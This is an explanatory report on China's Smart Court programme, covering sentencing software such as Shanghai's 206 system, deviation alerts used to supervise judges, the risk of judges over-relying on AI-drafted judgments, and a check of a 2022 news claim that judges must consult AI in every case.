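# China's Smart Courts and the risk that judges depend too much on AI when writing judgments

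## How Chinese judges decide cases and why courts turned to software

Since about 2016, Chinese courts have been digitising case handling and adding artificial intelligence (AI) to it under the Smart Court programme. Their software searches for similar earlier cases, suggests criminal sentences and warns when a judgment looks unusual. Since 2023, software has also drafted judgments. A human judge still signs each judgment and is responsible for it. The risk is that a judge who receives a finished draft stops checking it properly. The size of that risk depends a good deal on how Chinese courts work without AI.

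### Who decides a case

China has four levels of court. Basic people's courts, in counties and city districts, hear most cases first. The higher levels are the intermediate courts, a high court in each province, and the Supreme People's Court in Beijing, which also sets policy and builds software for the courts below it. A losing party can normally appeal once, to the next level up, and the appeal judgment is final unless a court reopens the case. Few disputes reach the Supreme People's Court. It accepted 29,154 new cases in 2025, while courts nationwide accepted 37.486 million, according to *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (Zhu and Finder, 2026), an annotated English account of the court's yearly report to the legislature.

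A single judge hears simple cases. Others go to a panel, usually of three, which decides by majority. A panel may include people's assessors, who are lay members sitting beside the professional judges. China has more than 341,000 of them, according to China Daily's *China has over 341,000 people’s assessors*. Each court also has an adjudication committee, made up of its president, vice-presidents and some senior judges. The committee considers difficult or sensitive cases based on the panel's report, and the panel must follow its decision, even though most committee members did not attend the hearing.

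Judges also have assistants, who may draft judgments under a judge's direction. Chinese judges already sign judgments that someone else drafted, so a fair test of machine drafting would compare it with drafting by assistants as well as by judges themselves.

### Responsibility and supervision

For a long time, court leaders approved judgments before judges could issue them, and a judge who had heard the whole case might have to sign a result that a superior preferred. Reforms from about 2015 aimed to end this. Under the judicial responsibility system, whoever hears a case decides it and is responsible for its quality for life. Judges are liable only if they deliberately break the law, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong decision with serious consequences. They are not liable for a reasonable difference of opinion about the law.

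Court presidents and division heads nevertheless kept powers to monitor judges' cases and call for review, known together as trial supervision. They can ask a judge to report on certain cases, including disputes that may affect social stability and cases whose result may conflict with earlier judgments. Leaders who disagree with a draft judgment can ask the judge or panel to reconsider it, or send the case to a meeting of judges or to the adjudication committee, but they may not rewrite the draft themselves.

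Under Zhang Jun, the current president of the Supreme People's Court, this supervision has grown into a routine in which court leaders read draft judgments before they are issued. Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II*, call it a notable concern of his and point to his explanation of how it differs from the old approval system. Court leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People’s Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), or roughly 39 for every 100 of the 36.2 million matters that courts concluded that year. The court did not report how often a review changed the outcome, so it is hard to tell whether the reviews are a light second reading or effectively a return to the old approval system.

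Judges are personally liable for their decisions, and a superior may question a decision before it is issued. A judge who can point to similar cases with the same result has a defence if anyone later calls the judgment wrong, and has less to explain to superiors. Software that supplies those cases is therefore useful to a cautious judge for reasons that have little to do with saving time. It is unclear how often judges are held liable. The Supreme People's Court reported that 995 members of local court staff faced investigation and discipline in 2025, but those cases concerned abuse of judicial or enforcement power, and the figure does not separate out judges who merely got a case badly wrong.

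### What goes into a judgment

A Chinese civil judgment follows a set order, and an invented case shows which parts require the judge to make decisions. Ms Chen sues Mr Liu for 100,000 yuan that she says she lent him, and Liu answers that he has already repaid 30,000 yuan. The judgment first gives the parties' names and the history of the proceedings, then sets out Chen's claim and Liu's defence. Copying these from the pleadings is largely clerical, though a careless summary can leave out a defence.

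The judgment then sets out the facts the court found. Neither side contests the date and amount of Chen's original bank transfer, so the judge only has to copy them down. But Liu sent Chen 30,000 yuan in March, and Chen says it was payment for furniture. A judge who writes "the defendant repaid 30,000 yuan" is deciding that dispute in Liu's favor, even though the sentence reads like narrative.

The judge then states the disputed issues, often in a sentence or two, such as whether the March transfer repaid part of the loan. This looks like a summary and is easy to hand over to an assistant or a program. But if an issue is left out here, the judge probably won't address it later in the judgment, so someone has to check the list against what the parties argued.

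The reasoning section explains how the law applies to the facts found to reach the result. The judge says which party had to prove what, why the furniture story fails or succeeds, and which legal rule governs the interest. Almost all of this requires the judge to make decisions, though quoting the statute is clerical once the judge has decided that it applies. The judgment ends with the result, which is that Liu must pay 70,000 yuan with interest by a certain date, and that the parties may appeal. Calculating the interest is arithmetic, but the judge has to choose the rate and the starting date.

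*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of court AI in Brazil, China and the United States, describes drafting as laborious work in which judges write almost identical judgments again and again. The description comes from IBM, which has systems to sell, so it deserves some caution, but the mix of cases in China lends it support. By the Supreme People's Court's count, courts of first instance concluded about 4.79 million disputes over loan contracts and 2.24 million over sales contracts in 2025. Many of these must have closely resembled Chen against Liu, though often with no furniture involved.

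China's top court also wants judges to do more in their reasoning. At a national court conference in November 2026, it reported that the share of civil rulings already in force that courts changed or sent back had fallen from 0.16% in 2023 to 0.09% in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *2023年1月至今年9月，全国法院收案1.66亿件、结案1.61亿件* (2026). It conceded that the public's sense of fairness did not match those numbers, and told judges to respond more specifically to what the parties had disputed. The percentages are the court's own and include only rulings that a court corrected, so they miss mistakes that nobody challenged. A tool that quickly produces fluent reasons could help judges meet this demand, but it could also make the reasons longer without making them respond any better to the dispute.

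### Too many cases, and a demand for like results

Chinese judges describe their situation as "many cases, few people". In 2017 a reform limited the title of judge to a selected quota, and the number of judges fell from over 210,000 to about 120,000, according to state broadcaster figures cited in Caixin's *Why Fewer Criminal Appeals Cases Are Getting Heard in China* (2023). Litigation was rising at the same time. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Courts Facing Litigation Explosion* (2019) reported that in some courts each judge already handled over 500 cases a year on average. Caseloads are still heavy in big commercial cities such as Shenzhen.

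Chinese courts accepted 37.486 million matters in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court. These figures exclude disputes that mediators settled before trial. Courts concluded 36.2 million matters, which would be about 300 per judge, or more than one every working day, if there were still about 120,000 judges. This estimate is rough because the count of judges is eight years older than the caseload figures. It also includes enforcement, the collection of what earlier judgments ordered, which made up 29% of the matters and seldom requires a long reasoned text. Without enforcement, the estimate falls to about 210 per judge.

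Caseload growth has since slowed. Courts accepted 32.71 million cases from January to September 2026, up 1.48% from the same period in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026). Civil and commercial cases, which most of the drafting tools are designed for, fell slightly, while enforcement cases rose by about a tenth. The top court still called the shortage a prominent problem that November, but a court that buys drafting software in late 2026 is dealing more with a burden built up over time than with a new surge of civil suits.

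Courts are also under pressure to decide similar cases consistently. Earlier judgments do not generally bind Chinese judges as precedents bind judges in England or the United States, and with thousands of courts, similar disputes can end differently from one city to the next. The Supreme People's Court has tried to reduce these differences by selecting model cases. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Building Case Database to Ensure Law Is Applied Consistently* (2023) reported that the court had collected over 2,000 for a new public database by December 2023. By the time of the court's 2026 work report, the database held more than 5,300.

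Superiors can also measure consistency. The November 2026 conference called for software that automatically sends judges similar cases, compulsory searches for such cases, submission of drafts for leaders' review, and warnings when a judge departs from the usual application of the law. According to Sun (2026), in *最高法：“案多人少”矛盾依然突出，要从源头上减少诉讼案件*, the stated aim was to move from blaming judges after an error to preventing the error. Judges could welcome all these measures as help, but supervisors can also use them to see, before a judgment is made, which judge is about to decide a case in an unusual way.

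### From expert systems to language models

The idea of using computers to help judge cases is decades old in China. In 1983 Li Keqiang, then a law lecturer at Peking University and later the country's prime minister, co-wrote an article urging courts to adopt computers. During the 1980s and 1990s Chinese researchers worked on expert systems for criminal sentencing, which follow rules that people write by hand. The user enters the facts, such as the sum stolen and whether the defendant confessed, and the program applies the rules to suggest a sentence. It can handle only the situations its makers thought to write rules for.

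The courts spent years producing the data that their later software needed. Papagianneas (2024), in the doctoral dissertation *Smart courts, smart justice?*, traces the start of the smart court reform to a five-year plan from 2013. That year the Supreme People's Court launched websites for streaming trials and publishing judgments, and by November 2022 the judgments site held over 137 million decisions. These decisions gave developers data for programs that recommend similar cases or compare a new judgment with old ones. They also let outsiders study the courts, though less so since 2021, when the Supreme People's Court began to reduce what the site shows.

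The term "smart court" entered official use in the Supreme People's Court's 2016 work report. Zhou Qiang, the court's president at the time, wanted a system that would "leave traces throughout the trial and enforcement process", in Papagianneas's translation, and help standardise sentences in similar cases. Supervision was part of the design from the beginning. *Smart courts, smart justice?* argues that the reform also rests on the belief that automation can turn the administration of justice into a science, making it fairer and more efficient. On that view, helping judges is compatible with monitoring them, but people who think a good judgment sometimes has to depart from the pattern of similar cases will see a conflict.

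Beijing set the goals, and local courts tried different ways to meet them. The high courts of Jilin and Zhejiang, two early pilots, built quite different systems. Jilin moved its ordinary procedures online, while Zhejiang worked with Alibaba on disputes from the company's shopping sites. Much of the evidence about Smart Courts therefore concerns one city or province, and a result from Shanghai may not hold elsewhere. The Supreme People's Court is now moving all courts onto a single national platform.

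Before language models arrived in 2023, drafting software mostly filled in templates, so it did best with the routine parts of a judgment. The new models could also write the reasoning section.

### Terms for the AI and its errors

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes new text in response to a request. Given the pleadings and the hearing transcript in Chen's case, it might return four paragraphs explaining why Liu owes 70,000 yuan.

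By default, a language model writes from patterns it learned in training. With retrieval-augmented generation, it first looks up documents in a database and then uses them to write. For example, it might retrieve the Civil Code's articles on loans and three earlier judgments about disputed repayments, then draft from those. This makes it easier for a judge to trace the source of a statement, but the model can still retrieve the wrong case or misstate what a case says.

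A hallucination is model output that presents a false fact, statute or case as real. For example, a draft judgment might support its finding for Liu with a Shanghai High People's Court decision that does not exist. Lawyers in the United States have already submitted filings with fabricated citations, which Ferrari and colleagues list among the reasons American courts are cautious about AI.

The remaining two terms concern the person reading the draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or despite better evidence to the contrary. The judge in Chen's case would show it by accepting a draft that treats the March transfer as a repayment, although the file contains a furniture invoice for exactly 30,000 yuan. Over-dependence is relying on a tool more than its accuracy justifies, so that the judge's own check no longer catches the tool's errors.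 For example, after a year of sound drafts, a judge might stop opening the file in loan cases and then sign a draft that applies the wrong interest rate.

Heavy use alone does not prove over-dependence. A judge who accepts 95 of 100 AI drafts may have read all of them closely and found 95 good. To tell whether a judge depends too much on the drafts, one has to know how many contained errors and how many of those errors the judge caught.

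## Shanghai's 206 system and alerts about unusual judgments

Chinese courts had software that advised on sentences long before language models could draft a judgment. A district court in Shandong province introduced one such program in 2006. The best-known system is Shanghai's "206", which has been in use since July 2017. It covers criminal cases from the police file to the sentence. The Shanghai High People's Court developed it with iFlytek, a Chinese technology company. More than 400 officials from the courts, the police and the procuratorate (the prosecution service) advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to build in, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system. The system is now in its fourth version, and several other provinces use similar ones from iFlytek.

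### What 206 does in a criminal case

In an invented case, Mr Zhao is accused of stealing several phones from a shop. The system first extracts data from the file, such as the charge, the value of the phones and the times in Zhao's confession. It then compares the evidence with a standard for that type of crime. An iFlytek product manager told China Daily (2017) that the standard covers which evidence is essential and what makes a complete chain of proof. The system alerts the officer to gaps, such as a missing valuation of the phones, and to contradictions, such as Zhao confessing that he entered the shop at nine when the video shows him there at seven.

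Official media presented these checks as a remedy for wrong criminal judgments, which they blamed partly on weak or illegal evidence. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, a Shanghai police officer claimed in 2019 that the software made it impossible to fabricate or omit evidence. The software could plausibly catch a missing checklist item, but a forged valuation consistent with the rest of the file would presumably pass.

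Next, the system brings up similar cases and suggests whether to detain Zhao before trial. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports that it uses more than 50 variables to recommend a sentence, from his employment history to whether the victim has forgiven him. The system learned from past cases how these variables affect sentences. From each case, developers extracted the punishment the statute allows, the starting point for the basic offence, the circumstances that raise or lower it, and the sentence the court gave.

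Zhao may hear the prediction before any judge sees it. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure that offers leniency in return for a guilty plea, and prosecutors may show defendants the predicted range while negotiating. Zhao's lawyer has no access to the system and cannot test how it produced the range. In *司法人工智能*, a study of the legal risks of 206, Liu Zifan (2022) likewise warned that the software strengthens the authorities and could upset the balance between prosecution and defence.

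The system also does clerical work at trial. In January 2019, when the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court first formally used it in a hearing, it displayed material on screens in response to a spoken command and transcribed what each person said, according to Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*. The judge can consult the system's recommended sentence and is free to disregard it.

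### Faster cases and more agreement

By April 2019 the system had helped handle over 31,000 criminal cases, according to a Shanghai Law Society count reported in Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019). The count covers cases that passed through the software and doesn't measure how often the software changed what anyone did.

Wu and Lin obtained more useful data from Shanghai's procuratorate. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

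That ten-point gap may mean that the software improved the recommendations, or that prosecutors mostly used it in simple cases, which would have moved faster and caused less disagreement anyway. Also, if judge and prosecutor both look at predictions from the same past judgments, they will agree more often whether or not the predictions are right. Only the two researchers received the data, so outsiders cannot easily check which explanation fits.

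In Wu and Lin's fieldwork, prosecutors who saw the recommended number first found it very hard to move away from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. This is anchoring, the pull of a first number on later estimates. Wu and Lin also worry that responsibility becomes unclear, because a prosecutor or judge can blame the algorithm or its developer for a wrong sentence. They suggest that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. However, the anchoring they describe was among prosecutors, and a judge may read a prosecutor's recommendation more sceptically.

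### Xiao Baogong, a narrower tool

Xiao Baogong is named after Bao Zheng, a Song dynasty official celebrated in Chinese stories as an incorruptible judge. It performs only the last of 206's tasks, which is to compare the facts of a case with earlier judgments and suggest a penalty. The prosecutor or judge may ignore the suggestion. Xiao Baogong has no reported role in checking evidence or advising on detention, so the accuracy of its suggestion depends on the facts it receives. If the police overvalued Zhao's phones, the suggested sentence would probably be too long.

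Little is publicly known about where courts use Xiao Baogong or for which crimes. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists a "Little Judge Bao" that prosecutors in Guangdong have used since 2022. It may be the same product under a translated name. Programs of this kind can be simple. In a drunk-driving case, a judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in similar cases.

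A judge can look at such an average and then forget it, but it is harder to ignore when the court's software repeats the comparison on the finished draft.

### How a deviation alert works

Jiangsu province has had such software for years. The provincial high court's platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence and issues a warning if the actual sentence differs by more than a fixed threshold. Southeast University Law School's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted* (2018) reports that the school helped develop an early-warning system for differing judgments in similar cases, and that many local courts in Jiangsu were using it by 2018.

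Here is how an alert might arise in Zhao's case. All the numbers are invented. The software finds 200 similar thefts, in which most sentences fall between 10 and 14 months, and predicts 12 months for Zhao. The judge drafts 6. One simple measure of deviation divides the gap by the prediction:

(12 − 6) ÷ 12 = 50%

With a threshold of 30%, the normal range runs from 8.4 to 15.6 months, so the draft triggers an alert. The same draft would pass at 60%, while at 10% even a 14-month sentence, which lies within the usual cluster, would trigger an alert.

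The choice of similar cases matters just as much. Suppose Zhao returned the phones before anyone called the police, and that 20 of the 200 earlier thieves did the same and received 5 to 7 months. If the software matches cases only by the value of the goods and the defendant's record, it groups those 20 with the other 180, and they have little effect on its prediction. If it also matches by whether the thief returned the goods, it predicts about 6 months and no alert appears.

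The alert does not show the court leader why the draft sentence is low. The judge may have overlooked Zhao's earlier conviction, taken a bribe, or noticed the returned phones, which the software missed. The system also cannot catch an error that matches its own prediction. If the right sentence is 6 months and the judge carelessly drafts the predicted 12, the software issues no alert. A judge who takes the lack of an alert as confirmation depends too much on the software.

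*人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of sentencing deviations, built a similar measure and tested it on real judgments. It trained a model on 460,486 records from the national judgments website and used the gap between predicted and actual sentences to find unusual ones. Legal experts then examined two of the flagged cases. Their review can show what a real deviation looks like, but two cases are far too few to estimate how many flags are false alarms.

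In practice, the alert often goes to others besides the judge. In *被敞视的法官*, an analysis of how digital courts affect judges' power, Fan Chuanming (2024) describes systems that warn automatically when a draft departs seriously from a model built on similar cases, so that court presidents and division heads can supervise trials. In Shanghai, the software alerts these leaders to specific risks in a case to help them decide which drafts to review closely. Jia Yu (2024) writes in *论数字法院* that checking and answering alerts has become part of a judge's daily work. Jia is president of the Shanghai High People's Court, so he is describing his own project.

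### Why following the norm is cheaper

The argument that alerts make judges conform depends on the consequences of each choice for the judge. If Zhao's judge keeps the 6-month sentence, the judge may have to explain the returned phones to a division head and perhaps to a meeting of judges, and the system keeps a record. If a higher court later increases the sentence, the file shows that the judge had a warning. If the judge changes the draft to 12 months, the alert goes away and the judge doesn't have to explain anything. Zhao serves six more months and probably never learns about the alert.

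The system can put pressure on judges even if they do not believe the software is right. Fan argues that a judge who weighs effort and risk does best by limiting their own discretion and meeting the formal standard. This saves time, reduces the risk of liability and raises output, all of which help in performance reviews that affect promotion and bonuses. The pressure also applies before any alert appears, because a judge who knows that the system flags low sentences can avoid drafting one.

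In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork and court documents, Luo reports that judges must search for similar cases before ruling, that court authorities often define what counts as similar, and that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed. Luo argues that these rules create "a presumption against independent reasoning". One provincial high court described the change as a move from people watching people to algorithms watching people. Luo shows how the rules put pressure on judges, but does not count alerts or changed drafts, so the ‌strength of that pressure remains unclear from this account. Media reported in 2022 that judges nationwide must give written reasons for rejecting AI advice, a requirement that would add to the pressure.

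Poor software would make the burden on judges harder to justify. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, found that Chinese courts led the world in using automated pattern analysis to monitor judges and standardise decisions, but that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. They listed diminished judicial authority among the risks. If the 200 thefts in Zhao's case are a poor sample, his judge has to defend a sound sentence against a bad prediction, and the division head may be no better able than the judge to tell that the prediction is bad.

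A deeper objection applies even to an accurate system. Wang Yijue (2025) points out in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* that a precisely predicted sentence is not necessarily a just one. A model can correctly predict that most judges would give Zhao 12 months even if most judges give too little credit for returning stolen goods. If every judge who would give more credit moves back towards 12 months, the next version of the model will be trained on their revised sentences, which will make 12 months seem even better supported.

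### Supervision written into software

Court leaders wanted these tools because the judicial responsibility system had taken away their power to approve judgments, and many were unsure how far they could supervise a case without interfering unlawfully. Judges resisted supervision in the name of independence. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that courts turned to software to settle this conflict by converting vague supervisory powers into fixed procedures.

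One of his examples is a platform at the intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan province. It scans incoming cases for the sensitive types that leaders are meant to supervise and sends these to a court leader, who must choose a response from a list. The platform records the choice or a failure to respond. If a judge breaks a procedural rule, for example by missing a deadline, the platform can freeze the case until a leader releases it. A platform in Jiangxi province also identifies sensitive cases and checks for procedural errors at 41 points.

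These warnings flag types of case and missed steps rather than comparing criminal sentences, but they show where a deviation alert goes after the judge sees it. Yibin's rules also limit court leaders by forbidding oral instructions to judges, so a leader who disagrees with a ruling has to object on the record. A judge who fears a private phone call from the court president might well prefer this to the old system. Papagianneas nevertheless concludes that the software lets the party-state intervene more systematically in the cases it cares about, while routine cases continue under ordinary legal rules.

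His evidence comes mainly from the courts' own reports on model projects, and he says it cannot show how judges behave under these systems. The Jiangxi report does include admissions that some local courts hardly used the platform and that first-instance judges were reluctant to object when a higher court overturned their decisions, even though they were invited to reply on the platform. Those judges were deferring to senior judges rather than to a program, but judges may defer in much the same way to an alert that also draws a senior judge's attention.

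### What alerts can catch

Supporters of alerts reasonably reply that many departures from the norm are simply mistakes. Jia gives examples from Shanghai in which software compares related cases and finds that two courts have awarded compensation for the same loss, or that a draft cites the wrong provision. A judge can resolve this kind of alert by checking a fact, and loses nothing of value by following it, because no judge needs the freedom to make such errors.

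Alerts can also reveal patterns across cases. Shanghai's software found that clients of certain representatives received suspended sentences far more often than normal, which suggested corruption. The system now monitors cases involving those representatives and prompts court leaders to review them within a set period, though an honest representative who is good at winning suspended sentences could also be flagged. Another model was used to find lawsuits that relied on fake vehicle sales to claim the proceeds of auctioned Shanghai licence plates, and it produced 923 leads. Jia writes that the courts dealt with these according to law, but he does not say how many turned out to be fraudulent.

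The case for comparing sentences rests on evidence that they depend partly on the judge. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, Wu Yuhao (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, and found that differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, but a small number departed markedly from it, some of them for several crimes. Wu proposes respecting the discretion of the majority and concentrating on that small group.

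This finding supports monitoring judges' sentences over many cases rather than sending an alert on every draft. A judge whose sentences are consistently far from those of colleagues, across many cases and several crimes, is a much better target than a judge who once gave Zhao 6 months, partly because one missing fact, such as the returned phones, is less likely to explain the difference. Zhou Shaohua (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视*, adds that no two criminal cases are identical and that some differences between similar cases make the result fairer. A fixed threshold can't separate these differences from unjustified ones, so a person has to do it, and that person needs enough time and independence to sometimes decide that the judge was right.

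In *从经验理性到数字理性*, Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024), three judges at a Shanghai district court, propose adding a deviation alert to the software that suggests similar cases, although they also list problems with its data, algorithms and use. One of them sits in the court's leadership group, so the proposal may reflect a supervisor's needs as much as those of a judge with a heavy caseload.

### How often alerts fire

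No Chinese court appears to have published how often its system issues deviation alerts or how often judges change their drafts after receiving one. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the alerts mainly correct mistakes or discourage unusual but sound decisions.

The available numbers measure how widely the software has spread. By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had systems that could automatically suggest similar cases, according to an annual survey of court technology cited by Fan. Jia reports that by June 2024, Shanghai's courts had built 1,390 models for their digital court programme and put more than 320 into the case-handling system. Many of these models check paperwork or procedure rather than the length of a sentence. Jia also concedes that some expensive earlier systems were very rarely used, and alerts cannot put pressure on judges who never open them.

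According to a tender notice for the second phase of Shanghai's digital court, the programme began in 2023 with supervision, by warning about flaws in cases, and the next step is to give judges more direct help with their work. Judges will therefore get this help through a system they already know as a way for superiors to check on them.

Even a published alert rate would not show whether the alerts improved judgments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a court has 1,000 alerts a year and judges change 700 drafts. The judges may have corrected errors or given up defensible decisions to avoid an argument. A court with only 10 alerts might have excellent judges, or judges who learned to stay within the range. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare the spread of sentences before and after a court introduced the alerts, and have independent lawyers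 read a sample of drafts from before and after the judges' changes. The public judgments website could have supported the comparison of sentences before its cutbacks, but the drafts have never been public.

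## The 2022 report that judges must consult AI in every case

The claim that Chinese judges must give written reasons for rejecting AI advice comes from a July 2022 story by Stephen Chen in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reported that AI now had a role in every verdict and that judges had to consult it on every case. If the story were right, over-dependence would be close to official policy, because rejecting the AI's advice would always take more work than accepting it.

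### How the story changed as it spread

By 13 July, the Daily Mail's *China uses AI to 'improve' courts* (2022) had reported that the duty applied "by law" and attributed it to the Supreme People's Court. Five days later, ADN America's *China using AI to 'improve' courts, flag 'perceived human errors'* (2022) repeated this, citing the Daily Mail. The Decoder, a technology news site, went further and described a Supreme Court rule requiring judges to follow the AI's advice or put a written justification in the file. Neither ADN America nor The Decoder cited a statute or a numbered rule.

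Stephen Chen also wrote that the system "alters perceived human errors, if any, in a verdict", which sounds as if software can overrule a judge. "Alters" may be a slip for "alerts". The Daily Mail wrote in its headline that computers correct the errors, but in its text that the AI was "alerting" them, and ADN America wrote that the AI flags them.

Stephen Chen cited a report in an engineering journal by Xu Jianfeng, director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre. That report, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), is about how to connect tens of thousands of computer systems that Chinese courts built separately. It does not say that judges must consult AI or explain why they reject its advice. It lists tools that can help judges, including recommendations of statutes and similar cases, help with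 drafting, and "intelligent error correction for judicial documents". The last of these is presumably the origin of the claim that AI alters verdicts, but it seems to mean proofreading documents rather than reviewing judges' decisions.

The paper's closest statement to "every case" is that the systems reach the desktops of all judges, which does not mean that judges have to obey them. Judges also had no single AI to consult, since each court paid for and ran its own systems, and the top court's job was largely to link them.

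The figures also changed between the paper and the newspaper. Xu and colleagues claim that the Smart Court can cut judges' clerical work by more than 30%. The newspaper reported a cut of over a third in a judge's average workload, which is a much bigger claim, since clerical work is only part of the job. The paper also says the public avoided 200,000 person-years of travel from 2019 to 2021, which the newspaper gave as 1.7 billion working hours. That conversion assumes about 8,500 hours in a person-year, or nearly every hour of the calendar year. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the saving would be 400 million hours. Outsiders can't check the original figures, because the paper gives no method for them and its lead author runs the court's technology centre.

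So the duty to consult AI must have come from somewhere else. The most likely explanation is that the reporter combined the paper with the court's rules on similar-case search, which make some searches compulsory and require a written record. This is a guess that only the newspaper could confirm.

### Which cases need a search

The Supreme People's Court issued guidance on similar-case search on 27 July 2020, and it took effect four days later. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* (2020), a post on a specialist blog about the court, goes through its articles. A judge must search when:

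- the judge proposes to send the case to a meeting of judges or to the adjudication committee;
- the legal rule is unclear, or courts have not settled on one;
- a court president or division head asks for a search under their powers of trial supervision;
- other circumstances call for one.

The last item is vague enough to cover many cases, but Wang and Sun (2020), in *Commentary on Supreme Court’s Guiding Opinions on Similar Cases*, read the list as letting courts skip the search in some routine cases. The invented loan dispute from earlier would normally be one of these, because the parties disagree about whether 30,000 yuan was payment for furniture, which case law can't settle.

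Some provinces went further. Wang and Sun, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, report that Beijing's high court had asked for a search in all ordinary civil cases since December 2019, and that Jiangsu's high court introduced mandatory search reports in July 2020. Civil judges in Beijing were therefore asked to search in roughly every case, but they were not asked to consult AI. In December 2021, the Supreme People's Court further clarified when a search is due, according to CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards* (2021).

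Even the real duty was not quite "by law". *PRC Supreme Court issues Guiding Opinion on using 'Precedents'*, an earlier note by the law firm CMS, explains that such guiding opinions are not technically law, although they normally bind courts in practice.

### Whether the search must use AI

The 2020 guidance lets judges choose how to search for cases. They can search by keyword, by the article of a statute, or by following links from a related case, and they can use the top court's databases or others. Judges could use software that suggests cases automatically, which was already widespread by 2022, but an ordinary database search was enough.

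Six weeks before the newspaper story, Yuan (2022), a law student, described internships at courts in three cities in *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*. Yuan often did the searching instead of the judge, and the judge's assistant reviewed the results thoroughly before passing them on. This is one student's experience and may not be typical, but it is hard to reconcile with a national rule that judges must consult AI in every case.

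The judge in charge of the case is responsible for the accuracy of the search, even if someone else does it, and must compare the results with the case to decide whether they are really similar. Where a search is compulsory, the judge must also record it, either in the internal report on the case or in a separate search report. The record covers who searched, when, on which platform and by what method, what they found, and how the judge used it. It goes into the case file, but the parties and their lawyers cannot see the internal report.

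### What happens when a judge departs from the results

How closely judges must follow the search results depends on the kind of case found. Guiding cases, a small set that the Supreme People's Court formally designates, rank highest. Judges must "refer to" these unless a newer law or judicial interpretation conflicts with them. Wang and Sun treat this requirement as binding in effect. Judges consider all other cases but may decide differently.

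Judges owe the duty to explain mostly to the parties. If the lender's lawyer in the loan dispute cites a guiding case, the judge must state in the reasoning section whether the court referred to it, and why. If the lawyer cites an ordinary judgment from the next county, the judge may respond in another way, such as orally at the hearing. Supreme People's Court Monitor expected judges to prefer responding orally, because it reduces their risk under the judicial responsibility system.

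None of this requires a judge to justify rejecting a program's recommendation. But the search report records how the results were used, so a judge who found a closely similar case and ignored it would have to account for that somehow. This may be where the "written explanation" in the news came from.

The practice is somewhat bureaucratic, which could easily mislead a foreign reader. In Clarke and Yuan's exchange on *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, the legal scholar Donald Clarke compares it to "a bureaucratic machine striving for error reduction". He points out that cases more than three years old count for little in a search, which makes more sense if the aim is to stop courts contradicting each other now than if it is to respect precedent.

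These texts support the newspaper's claim that court software recommends laws and similar cases and helps draft documents, although the evidence of how widely it is used comes from the courts themselves. The newspaper was partly right about compulsion, since some judges had to search and keep a record. But the texts do not support the claim that judges nationwide must consult AI in every case, or that they must follow it. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that the Supreme People's Court gave AI only an auxiliary role in December 2022. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court was still warning against relying on algorithms.

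Outsiders cannot check what each court's internal rules and case-handling software require. The deviation rules Luo describes suggest that some courts came fairly close to the newspaper's account, except that judges in those courts explain departures from earlier cases, and do so to a superior.

### The 2024 case database

The search duty became broader in 2024. The Supreme People's Court opened its People's Court Case Database to the public that February, and on 7 May it issued rules for the database that took effect the next day. According to Mok's *Supreme People's Court, Work Rules for the Development and Operation* (2024), the database holds guiding cases and "reference cases" that the court has approved. Editors condense each case, and several levels of the court review it before it enters the database.

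Under Article 19 of the rules, courts "shall search" the database when hearing a case and decide with reference to similar cases in it, according to the translation in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*. Read literally, this covers every case in the country. Finder, in *Update on the People’s Court Case Database*, reads it more narrowly, as requiring judges to include the database only when they are already searching for similar cases. The literal reading fits the wording better, but Finder's fits better with the 2020 guidance, which the court had not updated when she wrote, and with caseloads of a few hundred matters per judge a year. A cautious judge would probably run the search, since it takes a few minutes.

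Under the 2020 guidance, judges had to respond in the judgment only to guiding cases that a party cited. The new rules extend this to any database case a party cites, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Guidelines for Chinese Court Case Database* (2024). If the lender's lawyer cites a database case about disputed repayments, the judge can no longer respond to it only orally. The judge may borrow that case's reasoning but may not use the case as the legal basis for the ruling.

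Article 22 gives the duty some force by making database use part of how courts evaluate the quality of cases, and Finder notes that it is meant to count in judges' performance reviews. This incentive is more concrete than anything in the 2022 news story. But it pushes judges towards cases that people selected and edited, and nothing in the published excerpts requires judges to use AI to find them.

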